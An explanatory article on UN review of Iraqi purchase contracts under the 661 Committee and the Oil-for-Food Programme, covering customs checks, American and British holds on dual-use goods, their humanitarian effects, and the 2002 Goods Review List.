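# Iraq's 661 Committee, Dual-Use Contract Review and the Oil-for-Food Scandal

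## How was an Iraqi purchase contract reviewed before 2002?

In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 661, which imposed an embargo on trade with Iraq and set up the 661 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to oversee it. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in early 1991, but the Council kept the embargo and would let Iraq export oil freely only once it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. From 1996 the Council let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on civilian goods under the Oil-for-Food Programme (the Programme), which it renewed in phases of about 180 days. In central and southern Iraq, Iraqi ministries, not the UN, chose the suppliers and signed the contracts. Officials in several capitals and in New York then examined each contract before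 any goods could be shipped. Suppose, for example, that in 1998 an Iraqi ministry wanted water pumps from a Swedish manufacturer.

### From the distribution plan to New York

The pumps first had to appear in the distribution plan, Iraq's list of intended purchases for the phase. Iraq drafted the plan, and staff of the Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP), the part of the UN Secretariat that ran the Programme from October 1997, could suggest changes before the Secretary-General approved it. Vernon Kulyk, a Canadian customs officer who reviewed contracts at OIP from July 1998 to March 2001, told a US Senate subcommittee that the plan was like a large shopping list, with sectors such as food, medical supplies, electricity, and water and sanitation (*Statement by Vernon P. Kulyk*, 2005). The list kept growing during his time there. In May 1998 the Secretary-General had authorised an enhanced plan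 that paid for civilian infrastructure as well as relief goods, and by 2003 the Programme covered 24 sectors.

Once pumps were on the plan, the ministry could negotiate price and terms with any company it liked. The company could not send the contract to the committee itself. It had to submit it through its own country's permanent mission to the UN, and some governments used this step as a first filter. After the war, Paul Volcker led an investigation of the Programme, known as the Volcker inquiry. According to its report, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Independent Inquiry Committee, 2005), a Swedish application went to the National Board of Trade for an export licence, then to the European Union's Legal Secretariat, and last to the Swedish mission in New York. French officials said they selected their companies with care. Russia's Ministry of Agriculture rejected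 20 to 30 per cent of companies' applications to take part, according to its officials, but it looked at a contract's financial terms only when one of the parties raised a concern. Kulyk testified that OIP assumed the missions had done their best but did not rely on this.

UN agencies directly bought most of the goods for the three Kurdish governorates in the north. The committee still had to approve the contracts, though Kulyk thought they received less scrutiny than Iraq's own.

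### What the customs experts checked

The pump contract then went to OIP, where customs experts reviewed applications in order of arrival. As a rule, no expert reviewed a contract from his or her own country, but Kulyk conceded that the understaffed office may not have followed this strictly when contracts piled up. Many missions also stayed in regular contact with the experts of their nationality. Kulyk once received an anonymous fax alleging that a Chinese supplier's $12 million contract was wildly overpriced. The fax disappeared from his desk, and he later learned that a Chinese colleague had sent it to the Chinese mission. OIP moved the colleague to the UN agencies' contracts.

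Under the committee's rules of August 1996, the Secretariat had to examine the details of price and value, whether the goods were on the approved list, and whether the escrow account, the UN-controlled account that received Iraq's oil revenue, had funds for the contract. According to Kulyk, the experts also asked whether the pumps suited their stated purpose in the water sector and looked for clauses that fell outside the Programme, such as performance guarantees. They insisted that every item have its own line. A contract for "assorted spare parts" would not pass, because inspection agents at the Iraqi border later had to match the cargo to each line of the contract before the supplier could be paid.

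To judge a price, an expert checked earlier contracts for similar goods, other suppliers' catalogues and the internet. If the pumps seemed overpriced, or a document was missing, the expert marked the application non-compliant and wrote to the manufacturer through the Swedish mission. The contract could not proceed until the expert changed its status, and both parties had to sign any amendment. If the manufacturer did not reply, the application became inactive.

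The United States had wanted a stronger check than this. In a June 1996 draft of the committee's rules, it proposed "humanitarian contract examiners", whom the committee would select and the Secretary-General appoint. Besides the tasks that the Secretariat eventually received, the examiners would have assessed whether prices matched world prices and market trends, and whether a contract showed signs of fraud or deception. A UN official reported at the time that Washington feared Iraq would sign fraudulent contracts involving illicit payments, as it later did. According to the notes of a UN steering group on Iraq, the other committee members were surprised but offered little opposition. The notes also mention practical and legal objections, and a worry that Iraq, which had signed its agreement with the UN only two weeks before, might use the proposal as a pretext to reopen the talks. The final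 rules omitted the proposal, and the Independent Inquiry Committee could not establish exactly why.

The committee received a customs report, in which the expert gave an opinion on the price (reasonable, slightly high or excessive, in Kulyk's account) and attached the correspondence with the supplier and any technical specifications. The chief customs expert or a deputy then checked the work and signed it too. Kulyk considered this a reasonable system, but by then he worked for Cotecna, the company that inspected goods at Iraq's border under a UN contract, so he was not a disinterested witness. The inquiry was much more critical. It found that very few reports contained any comment on price beyond a general remark that it seemed high. In one of the more precise reports, from July 2001, the expert put the price of some school desks at about 50 per cent above earlier applications. When a supplier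 defended its price, the expert passed the explanation on without evaluating it.

Felicity Johnston, chief customs expert from 1999 to 2003, told the inquiry that a company's explanation for its price only had to sound credible. If a company blamed the cost of steel, nobody checked whether steel prices had risen. She believed that OIP had no power to reject a contract outright for its price. Darko Mocibob, an OIP programme officer, agreed, but said the office sent back thousands of contracts on technicalities. He also acknowledged that an expert could have stopped a sale of 100 pencils for $10,000.

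Workload explains part of this. The third volume of *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (Independent Inquiry Committee, 2005) shows that the number of contracts rose from several hundred in the early phases to nearly 4,000 by the seventh, which began in late 1999. The number of items in those contracts rose from 8,571 in the first phase to 184,647 in the eighth, from June to December 2000. The latter averages more than 1,000 items a day over 180 days, for a team that still had only fifteen customs experts in 2003. The contracts also became harder to assess. By March 2001 they included deferred payment clauses, performance bonds, training and warranty goods, and Johnston's team found service contracts "nearly impossible" to price. John Ruggie, a former adviser to the Secretary-General, told the US Congress in 2004 that the committee had approved 36,000 contracts in all.

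### The no-objection deadline

OIP next circulated the pump application to the committee. Under the no-objection procedure, the committee approved a contract automatically unless a member objected by a set date. The rules of 1996 allowed two days for food, medicines and health supplies and seven days for everything else, so members had a week to consider the pumps. Kulyk remembered a limit of 48 hours for every contract, but the written rule is more reliable. He also misremembered the timing of the changes under resolution 1284, placing them after his departure in March 2001, although the Council adopted that resolution in December 1999.

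A member with doubts could reject the contract or place a hold on it, which suspended approval indefinitely. The committee made its other decisions by consensus, and here too a single member could block a contract that the other fourteen wanted. Contract review differed in that a contract could also pass without any member having read it.

The deadline covered only the members' first response, so it is a poor guide to how long a purchase took. An application could wait at OIP for a supplier's reply before that period began, and a hold could last for months after it ended. In October 2001, OIP kept a list of applications on which the missions that had placed holds had owed it an answer for more than 75 days.

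The Security Council kept operational control in a committee of national diplomats, which it had not done in most earlier operations, according to the first volume of the inquiry's report, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). The inquiry concluded that neither the Council nor the leaders of the Secretariat were clearly in command.

### The 1051 list and the green list

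In resolution 1051 of March 1996, the Council had created a separate procedure for dual-use goods, civilian items that could also help a weapons programme or the military. A corrosion-resistant pump, for example, can serve a chemical plant as well as a waterworks. Exporting states had to notify the UN when they sold Iraq anything on a list of dual-use items, the 1051 list. A joint unit of the two weapons inspectorates, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), handled the notifications. Listed goods were not banned. The procedure was meant to help the inspectors monitor Iraq's undertaking not to reacquire prohibited weapons, and the committee also learned from it which contracts contained possible dual-use items.

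In 2000 the committee asked UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, to comment on the dual-use potential of goods in Programme contracts. UNMOVIC's staff read the contracts at the same time as the customs experts, and UNMOVIC's comments went into the customs report. In October 2001 a revision of the 1051 list took a contract for personal computers and laptops off hold, although that month's customs report put the prices at about double the normal market value.

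The Council loosened control over less sensitive goods. By late 1999 it was under pressure to process contracts faster and reduce the number on hold, and in resolution 1284 it told the committee to approve lists of humanitarian items in advance, based on proposals from the Secretary-General. OIP could then approve a contract for items on this "green list", such as foods and medicines with no foreseeable military use, and notify the committee, whose members could not reverse the approval. Items subject to resolution 1051 were excluded. A contract also had to contain only listed goods, so one unlisted component in a shipment of pumps would have sent the whole contract to the committee. OIP sometimes sent the committee a green-list contract anyway because it was concerned about the price. Most contracts still needed the committee's approval until May 2002, when the Council began to require review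 only for goods on a list of sensitive items.

### Who read the contracts

Fifteen governments had the right to examine the pump contract, and two of them, the United States and Britain, routinely did so. The American mission to the UN sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies each examined it. The mission then told OIP which contracts to hold or block, as Washington instructed. American officials often wrote to the supplier for more information, usually through its country's mission. In London, the reviewers included Her Majesty's Customs and Excise, the Export Control Department of the Department of Trade and Industry, and the Ministry of Defence. British officials told the inquiry that they also weighed the humanitarian harm a hold could cause. Both governments looked mainly for dual-use goods. American and British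 officials estimated that the United States placed about 90 per cent of all holds and Britain about 10 per cent. Other members came to resent the two countries' record.

Johnston slightly overstated the case in telling the Independent Inquiry Committee that it was well known that only these two members reviewed the contracts. Germany and Japan also read applications closely while they held temporary seats on the 661 Committee, and Germany's export control office assigned a large staff to the task. Officials from the Netherlands, Norway and Syria said that their governments had never placed a hold.

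Capacity explains some of this. A Portuguese official thought that only the United States and Britain had the resources to screen the contracts. Access mattered too. Jean-David Levitte, formerly France's ambassador to the UN, wrote in 2004 that only the Americans and the British received complete contracts, because they had asked for them. He was defending France against accusations over the Programme at the time, but Mocibob, who had less reason to slant the account, confirmed that after resolution 1284 the other members no longer received full copies of every document.

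The United States and Britain, the two governments that read the contracts, also had little business of their own at stake, so their holds usually affected other countries' exporters. Kulyk recalled that most contracts came from the missions of France, China and Russia. Over the life of the Programme, Russian companies sold Iraq goods worth $3.8 billion and French companies $3.0 billion, while American and British companies together sold $406.5 million.

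## Why did the United States and Britain hold contracts, and were they right to?

The United States and Britain had good reason to examine what Iraq bought, because the Security Council had banned sales of arms, military equipment and anything useful to a weapons programme. Their holds went well beyond that purpose. By mid-2002, holds, nearly all American or British, had suspended contracts worth more than $5 billion. UN experts re-examined most of these contracts later that year. About half of them, with a third of the total value, contained nothing on the Council's new list of sensitive goods, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003).

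### A hold without an end date

Only the government that had placed a hold could lift it, because the 661 Committee made decisions by consensus. The members adopted this rule at their second meeting, in August 1990, and the minutes don't record why. The Security Council can pass a resolution with nine votes, provided that none of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) vetoes it. In the committee, temporary members, such as Canada and Tunisia in 2000, could block a purchase just as a permanent member could.

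The committee's chairman could not overrule a hold. The rules allowed the chairman only to consult members when they disagreed. One former chairman told the Independent Inquiry Committee that he found the role "most miserable" because the permanent members dominated a polarised committee.

The sanctions had no expiry date, so ending them required a new resolution, which Washington or London could veto. *Cool War*, a 2002 *Harper's Magazine* article by Joy Gordon, called this a "reverse veto". Gordon, an American academic who studies the ethics of international relations, wrote the most detailed criticism of the holds. She worked from confidential UN documents that anonymous sources had given her, so readers cannot check everything she reports.

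The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) that the rules also required a member that objected to one item to hold the entire contract. The supplier could not ship the harmless items separately while the governments argued about the suspect one.

### The grounds for holds

The United States and Britain held contracts mainly on dual-use grounds. An American official acknowledged to the Volcker inquiry that the United States understood the term more broadly than other members did, and said that this protected the integrity of the sanctions. The broader view had some legal basis. The 1051 list covered items relevant to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, but resolution 687, the ceasefire resolution of 1991, also barred conventional military equipment and spare parts. The UN's weapons inspectors could therefore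 find that a truck was not on their list while the United States still had a lawful reason to worry that the Iraqi military would use it.

GAO estimated that about 60 American officials examined proposed sales. They assessed each item's possible military use, whether it suited the body that had ordered it, and how that body had handled similar goods before. GAO also compared the committee's decisions with those on the export licences that American companies needed from their own government. In 2000 and 2001, Washington refused only four of the 503 licence applications that met the UN's requirements. American licensing rules were formally stricter, but American officials had already screened the contracts by the time the UN approved them. In effect, they applied their own export standards to companies from every other country.

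Both governments also held contracts because they lacked information. James Cunningham, the deputy American ambassador to the UN, defended the holds in the Security Council on 24 March 2000. A summary from the State Department's International Information Programs attributed more than a third of all holds to suppliers who had not properly described the goods or their end use. Peter Hain, a British Foreign Office minister, similarly said in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2000) that the missing details were often basic.

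This was a fair reason for a first hold, but it does not explain why some holds lasted so long. At a committee meeting in April 2000, the French delegate complained that a contract for intensive-care ventilators had been on hold for more than five months, although France had promptly sent the details the Americans wanted. Gordon describes a half-million-dollar contract for medical equipment that the United States held in February 2000. The company answered questions for two years, and the United States then gave a new reason and kept the hold. For some agricultural bagging equipment, American officials wanted written confirmation that "manual" placement of bags on a filling spout meant that a person placed them there.

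Washington's workload caused some of the delay. American officials told the inquiry that they sometimes placed a hold to give themselves time to read long documents. In April 2000 the American delegate announced the release of contracts worth $275 million and said the reason was that the United States had assigned more people and money to the reviews, not that its policy had changed. For those contracts, at least, the holds had lasted longer than security required.

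The supplier's identity and the contract's terms were also grounds for holds. Cunningham told the Council that the United States put holds on contracts with companies that had broken the sanctions, including Iraqi front companies that passed Programme revenue to the leadership. Most British holds concerned weapons of mass destruction or the way a contract was structured. A British official said London also often held contracts with high prices or after-sales commissions, but the inquiry found only one price-related hold among the contracts OIP had reported as possibly overpriced.

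### How many contracts were on hold?

The officials estimated the 90 to 10 split between American and British holds from memory, but other evidence supports it. GAO found in UN Secretariat data that the United States accounted for about 90 per cent of the contracts on hold in April 2002. The British share looks larger by value. Hain said in a Hansard answer in January 2001 that Britain had less than 2 per cent of contracts on hold, worth $595 million. All contracts on hold a few weeks later were worth $3.18 billion, which puts the British share at nearly a fifth, although both countries may have held some of the same contracts.

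OIP published the total on hold every week, and campaigners, ministers and auditors repeated its figures. The earliest figure in the table below, from a UN update, covers only humanitarian supplies, while later ones also include spare parts for the oil industry. UN (2000) reported that the total fell in May 2000 after new procedures were introduced. It then climbed. In early February 2001 holds amounted to 16.6 per cent of everything OIP had sent to the committee, according to figures that the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, a British group, circulated in CASI (2001). The share had been 10.6 per cent the previous July. The committee was suspending a larger proportion of what it received, so the growth of the Programme explains only part of the increase.

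A single decision could sharply change the total value of contracts on hold. In one week of May 2001, new holds came to $238.4 million, including $147 million for one electricity contract, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The committee released five telecommunications contracts in late June, but the total had still risen by about $100 million by the end of that week, according to UN (2001). Around the turn of the year, Benon Sevan, the head of OIP, wrote to the committee's chairman of his "grave concern" at an unprecedented surge in holds, in a letter that CASI publicised. The total did not level off until the spring. In the first week of March 2002, the committee released 47 contracts, many of them for vehicles, and suspended 37 others, according to the UN's *Weekly Update* (2002).

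| Date | Contracts on hold | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2000 (humanitarian goods only) | 516 | $1.26 billion | UN |
| End of April 2000 | not given | about $2 billion | UN |
| End of May 2000 | not given | $1.6 billion | UN |
| Early November 2000 | not given | about $2.2 billion | Hansard |
| Early February 2001 | not given | $3.18 billion | CASI |
| Mid-May 2001 | not given | $3.7 billion | UN News |
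| End of June 2001 | not given | $3.3 billion | UN |
| Around the end of 2001 | not given | nearly $5 billion | CASI |
| Early March 2002 | 2,093 | $5.27 billion | UN |
| April 2002 | over 2,100 | $5.1 billion | GAO |
| Late June 2002 | 2,202 | over $5.4 billion | UN Security Council |

The usual figure of about $5 billion for 2002 is slightly below the peak. The highest total in these records dates from late June, just before UN experts began re-examining the contracts.

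British ministers preferred to cite the number of contracts on hold rather than their value. In a parliamentary answer of March 2000, recorded in Hansard, Hain said that OIP had received over 17,500 applications, that more than 96 per cent of all contracts had been approved, and that Britain had only 166 on hold. No one has shown these figures to be wrong, but they count a contract for a shipment of flour the same as one for a power station. Around the end of 2001, according to UN data that CASI circulated, holds covered about 30 per cent by value of the contracts for electricity and for water and sanitation, and just under 25 per cent in education and in transport and communications. The French delegate said in April 2000 that almost 90 per cent of telecommunications contracts were on hold.

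### Vaccines, water, electricity and flour

The holds that most embarrassed Washington were on vaccines. In early 2001, Gordon writes, the United States had holds on $280 million of medical supplies, including incubators, cardiac equipment and infant vaccines against hepatitis, tetanus and diphtheria. The United States argued that Iraq might extract weakened live cultures from the vaccines, breed a lethal strain and put it in a weapon. UNICEF and other members of the Council objected, and European experts on biological weapons said this was impossible. Standard tetanus and diphtheria vaccines contain inactivated toxins and no live bacteria, so the argument as Gordon reports it could not have applied to those two. The United States lifted the holds in March 2001, after Reuters and the *Washington Post* had reported on them. Officials probably would not have given way so quickly if they had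 thought the danger serious.

The Americans had a better argument about water tankers. In 2001, they held contracts for tankers, arguing that Iraq might use them to carry chemical weapons. UNMOVIC's experts had no objection, since tankers with that type of lining were not on the 1051 list. Iraq was in a drought at the time, and many people had no clean drinking water. In the spring of 2002, GAO found a $34 million contract for water trucks still on hold while the United States waited for details of their composition and the weight they could bear. These were sensible questions, because the material of a tank determines which chemicals it can hold, and a heavy chassis can carry military loads as well as water. Most of the goods that UN experts later found to be on the new list of sensitive items were heavy vehicles. But a supplier could have answered both questions in a letter, and the experts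 also cleared various other vehicles that had been on hold.

The committee approved chlorine, although it was more obviously dangerous than a tanker. Iraq needed it to purify water, but armies have used it as a poison gas. The UN tracked every canister from the contract to the disposal of the empty container, and deliveries were regular. Gordon takes this as proof that monitoring could have replaced many holds. Britain's position was similar in principle. Hain told Parliament that Britain usually lifted its holds once it had assurances about end use or monitoring inside Iraq. But canisters are easier to count than pipes or spare parts, and after the weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, monitoring could no longer offer the same assurance for everything. It is difficult to defend the US decision, as Gordon describes it, to approve the chlorine but block the safety equipment for handling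 it, which the UN's own monitors also needed.

A hold on one item could make others useless, as holds on electrical equipment show. Iraq could buy a sewage-treatment plant, for instance, but not the generator to run it. According to Gordon, the country was then discharging 300,000 tons of raw sewage into its rivers every day. Generators can also power a weapons plant or an army base, but a reviewer who looks at one contract at a time will not see which others depend on it. OIP tried to correct this in February 2002, when it began giving the committee lists of the 10 to 15 most urgent items in each sector, chosen because critical systems depended on them.

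Flour is the hardest case to reconcile with a concern about weapons. In 2000, a Syrian company asked the committee to approve a contract to mill wheat that Iraq had grown but could not process. Russia, China, France and Argentina supported the request. The American delegate, Eugene Young, saw no need to hurry, because Iraq already had the flour that the Programme required, and wanted to wait for a study by the World Food Programme. He also said the focus should be on building capacity inside Iraq, which the United States had usually opposed. The British delegate had questions about transport and insurance, and the project did not go ahead. In Gordon's account, neither delegate mentioned dual use.

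### Were the reasons genuine?

The disagreement became public in the Council's debate of 24 March 2000. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, said that the situation in Iraq posed "a serious moral dilemma" for the UN, which was being accused of causing a whole population to suffer. The press report reposted by Global Policy Forum adds that the United States was blocking more than 1,000 contracts and that Cunningham released 70 of them at the debate. Annan asked for a mechanism to review holds, according to the UN briefing circulated by CASI (2000). In June he told the Council that holds had delayed urgent repairs to water and sanitation systems, which had affected health care.

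Russia, France and China criticised the American holds in the March debate, as Robert McMahon (2000) reported for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. China also told the Council that the Programme could never resolve the crisis and that the answer was to lift the sanctions (UN, 2000). A French official later told the inquiry that holds also gave Iraq an incentive to smuggle. This is a serious point, because a government that cannot buy a generator legally may buy one elsewhere, with no record of where it went. Companies from these three countries had the most business to lose, so the countries' complaints deserve some caution. The same caution does not apply to Canada, whose delegate called the number of holds "excessive", or to UNICEF.

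The United States replied that Iraq caused the suffering. Cunningham told the Council that Baghdad left supplies in warehouses, deliberately neglected some sectors, and ordered too little medicine and too few nutritional supplements. He also pointed out that 13 million tons of food had reached the country. For Britain, Hain added that Iraq's bureaucracy was delaying $1.1 billion of goods the committee had already approved, but in the same answer he put the value of contracts on hold at $2.2 billion.

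Gordon charges that the United States deliberately kept humanitarian goods to a minimum, and that security was often a pretext. Her book *Invisible War* extends this charge to the American definitions of "dual use" and "weapons of mass destruction", under which officials claimed that water pipes and laundry detergent could help Iraq make weapons. The reviewer for Times Higher Education summarised the American aim as keeping Iraq militarily weak indefinitely, or until a coup replaced Saddam Hussein.

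Her best evidence is the timing of some releases. In June 2001, while the United States was seeking support for sanctions reform, it announced that it would lift holds on $800 million of contracts, $200 million of which involved important Council members. A few weeks later, it lifted holds on $80 million of Chinese contracts. Russia blocked the reform, and the United States then placed holds on nearly every Russian contract. When Russia accepted a revised version in May 2002, the deal freed $740 million of Russian contracts that the State Department had described as a military risk. The UN's totals are consistent with a large release in mid-2001, although OIP credited its own lobbying for a temporary fall in holds that May.

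This is strong evidence that Washington used some holds as bargaining chips. The original objections may still have been sincere, since a government may trade away a concern it regards as real but minor. Officials who sat on the committee disagreed about the motive. One Dutch official told the inquiry that the United States held contracts in pursuit of "regime change" and had exaggerated suspicions. A Portuguese official thought the American and British holds restrictive but not arbitrary, and saw no malice in them. The Portuguese view better fits the ordinary cases, in which officials with a broad definition, too little time and no deadline had little reason to approve a contract. The Dutch view helps explain why nobody in Washington hurried to change the process.

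### What harm did the holds do?

Conditions improved most clearly in food, where holds mattered least. According to UN figures quoted by GAO, the average Iraqi consumed about 1,275 calories a day in 1996 and about 2,229 at the end of 2001, against a standard requirement of 2,100. A study commissioned by the Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that Iraq had maintained minimal standards of nutrition and health. The inquiry did not estimate how many lives the Programme saved. The calorie averages also do not show how many people were malnourished. In March 2000, Anupama Rao Singh of UNICEF told the 661 Committee that 25 per cent of children in central and southern Iraq were chronically malnourished and 9 per cent were acutely malnourished.

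The most famous figures, those for child deaths, are the least reliable. Gordon wrote in 2002 that the death rate among children under five had risen from about 50 per thousand in the late 1980s to nearly 130 in 1999, and that an estimated 500,000 children had died as a result of the sanctions. The 1999 rate came from a joint survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government. Household surveys after the 2003 invasion found no comparable rise, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the government had manipulated the results. Cunningham, defending the American position, contrasted low child mortality in the Kurdish north with higher figures in the rest of Iraq, presumably relying on the same survey. Without it, there is no sound count of the children who died because of the sanctions, let alone because of the holds.

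Much of the damage to Iraq's infrastructure occurred before there were any Programme contracts to hold. American bombing in 1991 targeted the electrical grid, and Pentagon officials told the *Washington Post* that year that they had meant the attacks on infrastructure to speed up the effect of the sanctions. By 1996 every sewage-treatment plant had broken down, and more than half of the workers in water and sanitation had left their jobs. The first goods from the Programme arrived in March 1997, so holds could slow the repairs but did not cause the collapse.

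A shortage of money also limited the repairs. Iraq rejected the Council's 1991 offer of limited oil sales and accepted a similar one only in 1996, while food shortages worsened. The Council then capped sales at $2 billion per phase, raised the cap in February 1998 and removed it in December 1999. Between 25 and 30 per cent of the revenue went to compensation for the invasion of Kuwait. Gordon calculated that the goods that had arrived by 2002 came to about $170 per person per year. With so little to spend, Iraq could not have rebuilt its water and power systems quickly even if the committee had approved every contract.

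The strongest evidence that the holds themselves caused harm concerns water. In 2001, UNICEF reported to the Council that access to drinking water had improved little under the Programme, and pointed to half a billion dollars of water and sanitation contracts on hold, a third of all those submitted. Up to 40 per cent of purified water leaked away or became contaminated in the pipes, while the United States held contracts for new pipes and for the bulldozers needed to lay them. The holds probably meant that more Iraqis drank dirty water for longer, but nobody has measured how many fell ill.

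The holds were not the only cause of delay. In February 2002, when $5.27 billion of contracts were on hold, another $10.8 billion of approved humanitarian supplies were still in production or on their way, according to the UN. Two months later Iraq stopped exporting oil for several weeks to protest Israel's military presence in Palestinian areas, which cost the Programme an estimated $1.3 billion. By then, approved contracts exceeded the money in the escrow account by $1.6 billion, and nearly 700 contracts for humanitarian supplies were waiting for funds. If the United States and Britain had lifted every hold that month, many of the suppliers would have had to wait for funds too.

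## What did the Goods Review List change in 2002?

Until May 2002, a contract needed the 661 Committee's approval unless it contained only goods on the green list. The Security Council reversed this rule in resolution 1409, which let Iraq buy any civilian goods through the Programme without the committee's approval except those on the Goods Review List (GRL). UN weapons experts, rather than diplomats, decided whether a contract contained listed items, and in the second half of 2002 they found some in about 4 per cent of applications. Holds were no longer the main obstacle, but many contracts were now delayed because suppliers had not provided technical details.

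### From "smart sanctions" to resolution 1409

Colin Powell, who became US Secretary of State in January 2001, believed that the sanctions were collapsing because Washington was being blamed for the suffering of Iraqi children. In March he told a Senate committee that the United States had to change the debate, according to the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq's *UN Watch* (2002). His policy became known as "smart sanctions", which meant fewer controls on civilian goods and stricter ones on military goods and smuggling.

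In May 2001 Britain, with American support, proposed letting Iraq import everything except the goods on a new dual-use list. The draft also asked Iraq's neighbours to stop smuggling, which neither they nor Iraq wanted. To keep up the pressure, the United States sought to extend the Programme for one month instead of the usual six, and Russia agreed. While it sought votes, Washington released contracts that included a $28 million order for mobile telephone equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had earlier accused of supplying fibre-optic cable for Iraq's anti-aircraft missile batteries. Russia still blocked the reform, and in July the Council renewed the Programme without it.

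On 29 November 2001, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1382 in a three-minute meeting. The resolution noted the proposed list and stated that the Council "will adopt" it from 30 May 2002, subject to any refinements the members agreed. This could mean that the Council had approved the list or that it had only promised to agree on one. A UN press release, *Security Council Extends Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme for Six Months* (2001), announced that the Council had approved the list, while the UN's news service reported the same day that the Council had taken note of it. The list annexed to the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2001) was dated 29 June 2001, so the members had postponed their dispute for five months without settling it.

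American and Russian officials negotiated the contents of the Goods Review List in three rounds of talks in early 2002. The Americans went to Moscow to speak directly to the government agencies concerned, and the Russians brought company officials to Washington to meet American technical experts. They reached agreement by the end of March, and the United States lifted its holds on Russian contracts as part of the deal. John Wolf, the American negotiator, insisted that the holds had been apolitical, but a diplomat told the *Financial Times* that the United States had never used holds so boldly to win agreement.

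The Council adopted resolution 1409 on 14 May 2002, again unanimously, after some last-minute delay by Syria. The resolution left out the controls on Iraq's borders. Two days later Jack Straw, the British Foreign Secretary, told the Cabinet that nobody could now legitimately blame the sanctions for Iraq's humanitarian problems, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, April to July 2002*, part of the British Iraq Inquiry's report. Baghdad called the continued embargo "a new harassment", according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002).

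Straw's remark suggests that public relations was a large part of the reason for the reform. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq pointed out that the Council had not based the reform on any study of what Iraqis needed. In 2000 the Council had decided that a team should investigate the humanitarian situation and report by that November, but nothing came of it. The reform may still have been useful, but meeting Iraqis' needs was not its main purpose.

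### From permitted goods to restricted goods

Both the green list and the GRL sorted goods in advance. Products missing from the green list had to go to the committee, even harmless ones that nobody had thought to include, whereas products missing from the GRL could go to Iraq. An oversight in drafting the green list delayed a bicycle or a sewing machine, but one in the GRL could let through something dangerous, so the American and British governments wanted the new list to be long and detailed.

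Resolution 1409 also stopped a single item from delaying a whole contract. If both parties to the contract agreed, the supplier could ship the unlisted items while the committee considered the rest.

### What was on the list?

*Letter dated 3 May 2002 from the Deputy Permanent Representative* (Cunningham, 2002) gave the Council the full text, which has 302 pages before the index. MEED gave the length as 332 pages, and the unofficial copy that the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq consulted ran to 480, about twice as long as the 1051 list. The drafters combined the 1051 list with controls from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of mainly Western states coordinates exports of arms and dual-use goods, and added a shorter list of items that neither covered.

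The list has chemical, biological, missile, nuclear and conventional sections. The conventional section takes up 160 pages, more than the other four together. Military goods as such do not appear, because resolution 687 banned them outright.

Most entries combine a type of product with a technical threshold, as these examples from Cunningham show:

| Item | Needed review if |
|---|---|
| Reactor vessels | corrosion-resistant, with a volume of at least 50 litres but less than 20,000 |
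| Valves | corrosion-resistant, with a smallest inner diameter of 12.5 mm or more |
| Autoclaves for infectious material | volume of 1,000 litres or more |
| Satellite navigation receivers | able to decrypt signals, or fitted with an antenna that can block out jamming |
| Hydrofoils with active foil control | able to reach 40 knots, fully loaded, in waves of 3.25 metres |

The list covered a pump only if it met three conditions. It had to be one of certain types, such as diaphragm, magnetic-drive or multiple-seal pumps, which engineers use when a leak would be dangerous. It had to be able to move at least 0.01 cubic metres a minute (600 litres an hour). It also had to be corrosion-resistant, with every surface that touched the chemical made of one of eleven kinds of material, including glass, titanium, fluoropolymers such as Teflon, and alloys with more than 40 per cent nickel.

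Suppose the Iraqi ministry from the earlier example orders two kinds of pump from Sweden. The large ones, which move river water through a treatment plant, are made of cast iron. They far exceed the flow threshold, but cast iron is not among the eleven materials, so the experts would clear them. Ordinary stainless steel would pass too, because it contains much less nickel than the listed alloys. The small ones are diaphragm pumps that add chlorine solution to the water. A pump that can deliver 900 litres an hour is on the list if all the parts that touch the solution are fluoropolymer. A 300-litre model in the same material is not listed, and neither is a 900-litre model with a pump head of PVC, a cheaper plastic that the list omits.

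### Step by step through the new procedure

The ministry still signed the contract, and the Swedish mission still submitted it to OIP. The Council set out the remaining steps in an annex, which it reissued with additions in December 2002. The United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq ‘Oil-for-Food’ Programme* (2002) reproduces the later text.

OIP had ten working days to review and register the application, and could ask for missing technical information first. For 25 kinds of goods, including pumps, heavy vehicles and vaccines, suppliers had to fill in a standard information sheet. OIP might refuse to register an application without the sheet, according to the supplier guidance in the United Nations' *Minimizing Delays in Contract Approval*.

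UNMOVIC and the IAEA then had ten working days to compare the goods with the list. If they did nothing in that time, the application counted as approved. If they found nothing on the list, OIP told Iraq and the Swedish mission, and the manufacturer could ship the pumps and be paid once they arrived. A complete application for harmless goods could take up to 20 working days, or four weeks. On paper this was longer than the committee's old one-week deadline, but the application could not be put on hold afterward.

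The listed chlorine pump would take a different route. Under the United Nations' *Reconsideration procedures for GRL/687 item(s)*, the supplier received a notice and had ten working days to choose among four options. It could send new technical evidence and ask the experts to reconsider, remove or replace the pump, send the case straight to the committee, or first ask for a UN assessment of the humanitarian, economic and security effects of approving or refusing the pump. The assessment could take up to 30 days. A supplier replacing the pump had another 30 days to send an amendment signed by both parties. If the supplier did not answer, the case went to the committee.

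The rules were stricter for contracts with prohibited military items. The supplier could only contest the finding or amend the contract. Otherwise the whole application became ineligible, and the committee could not approve it.

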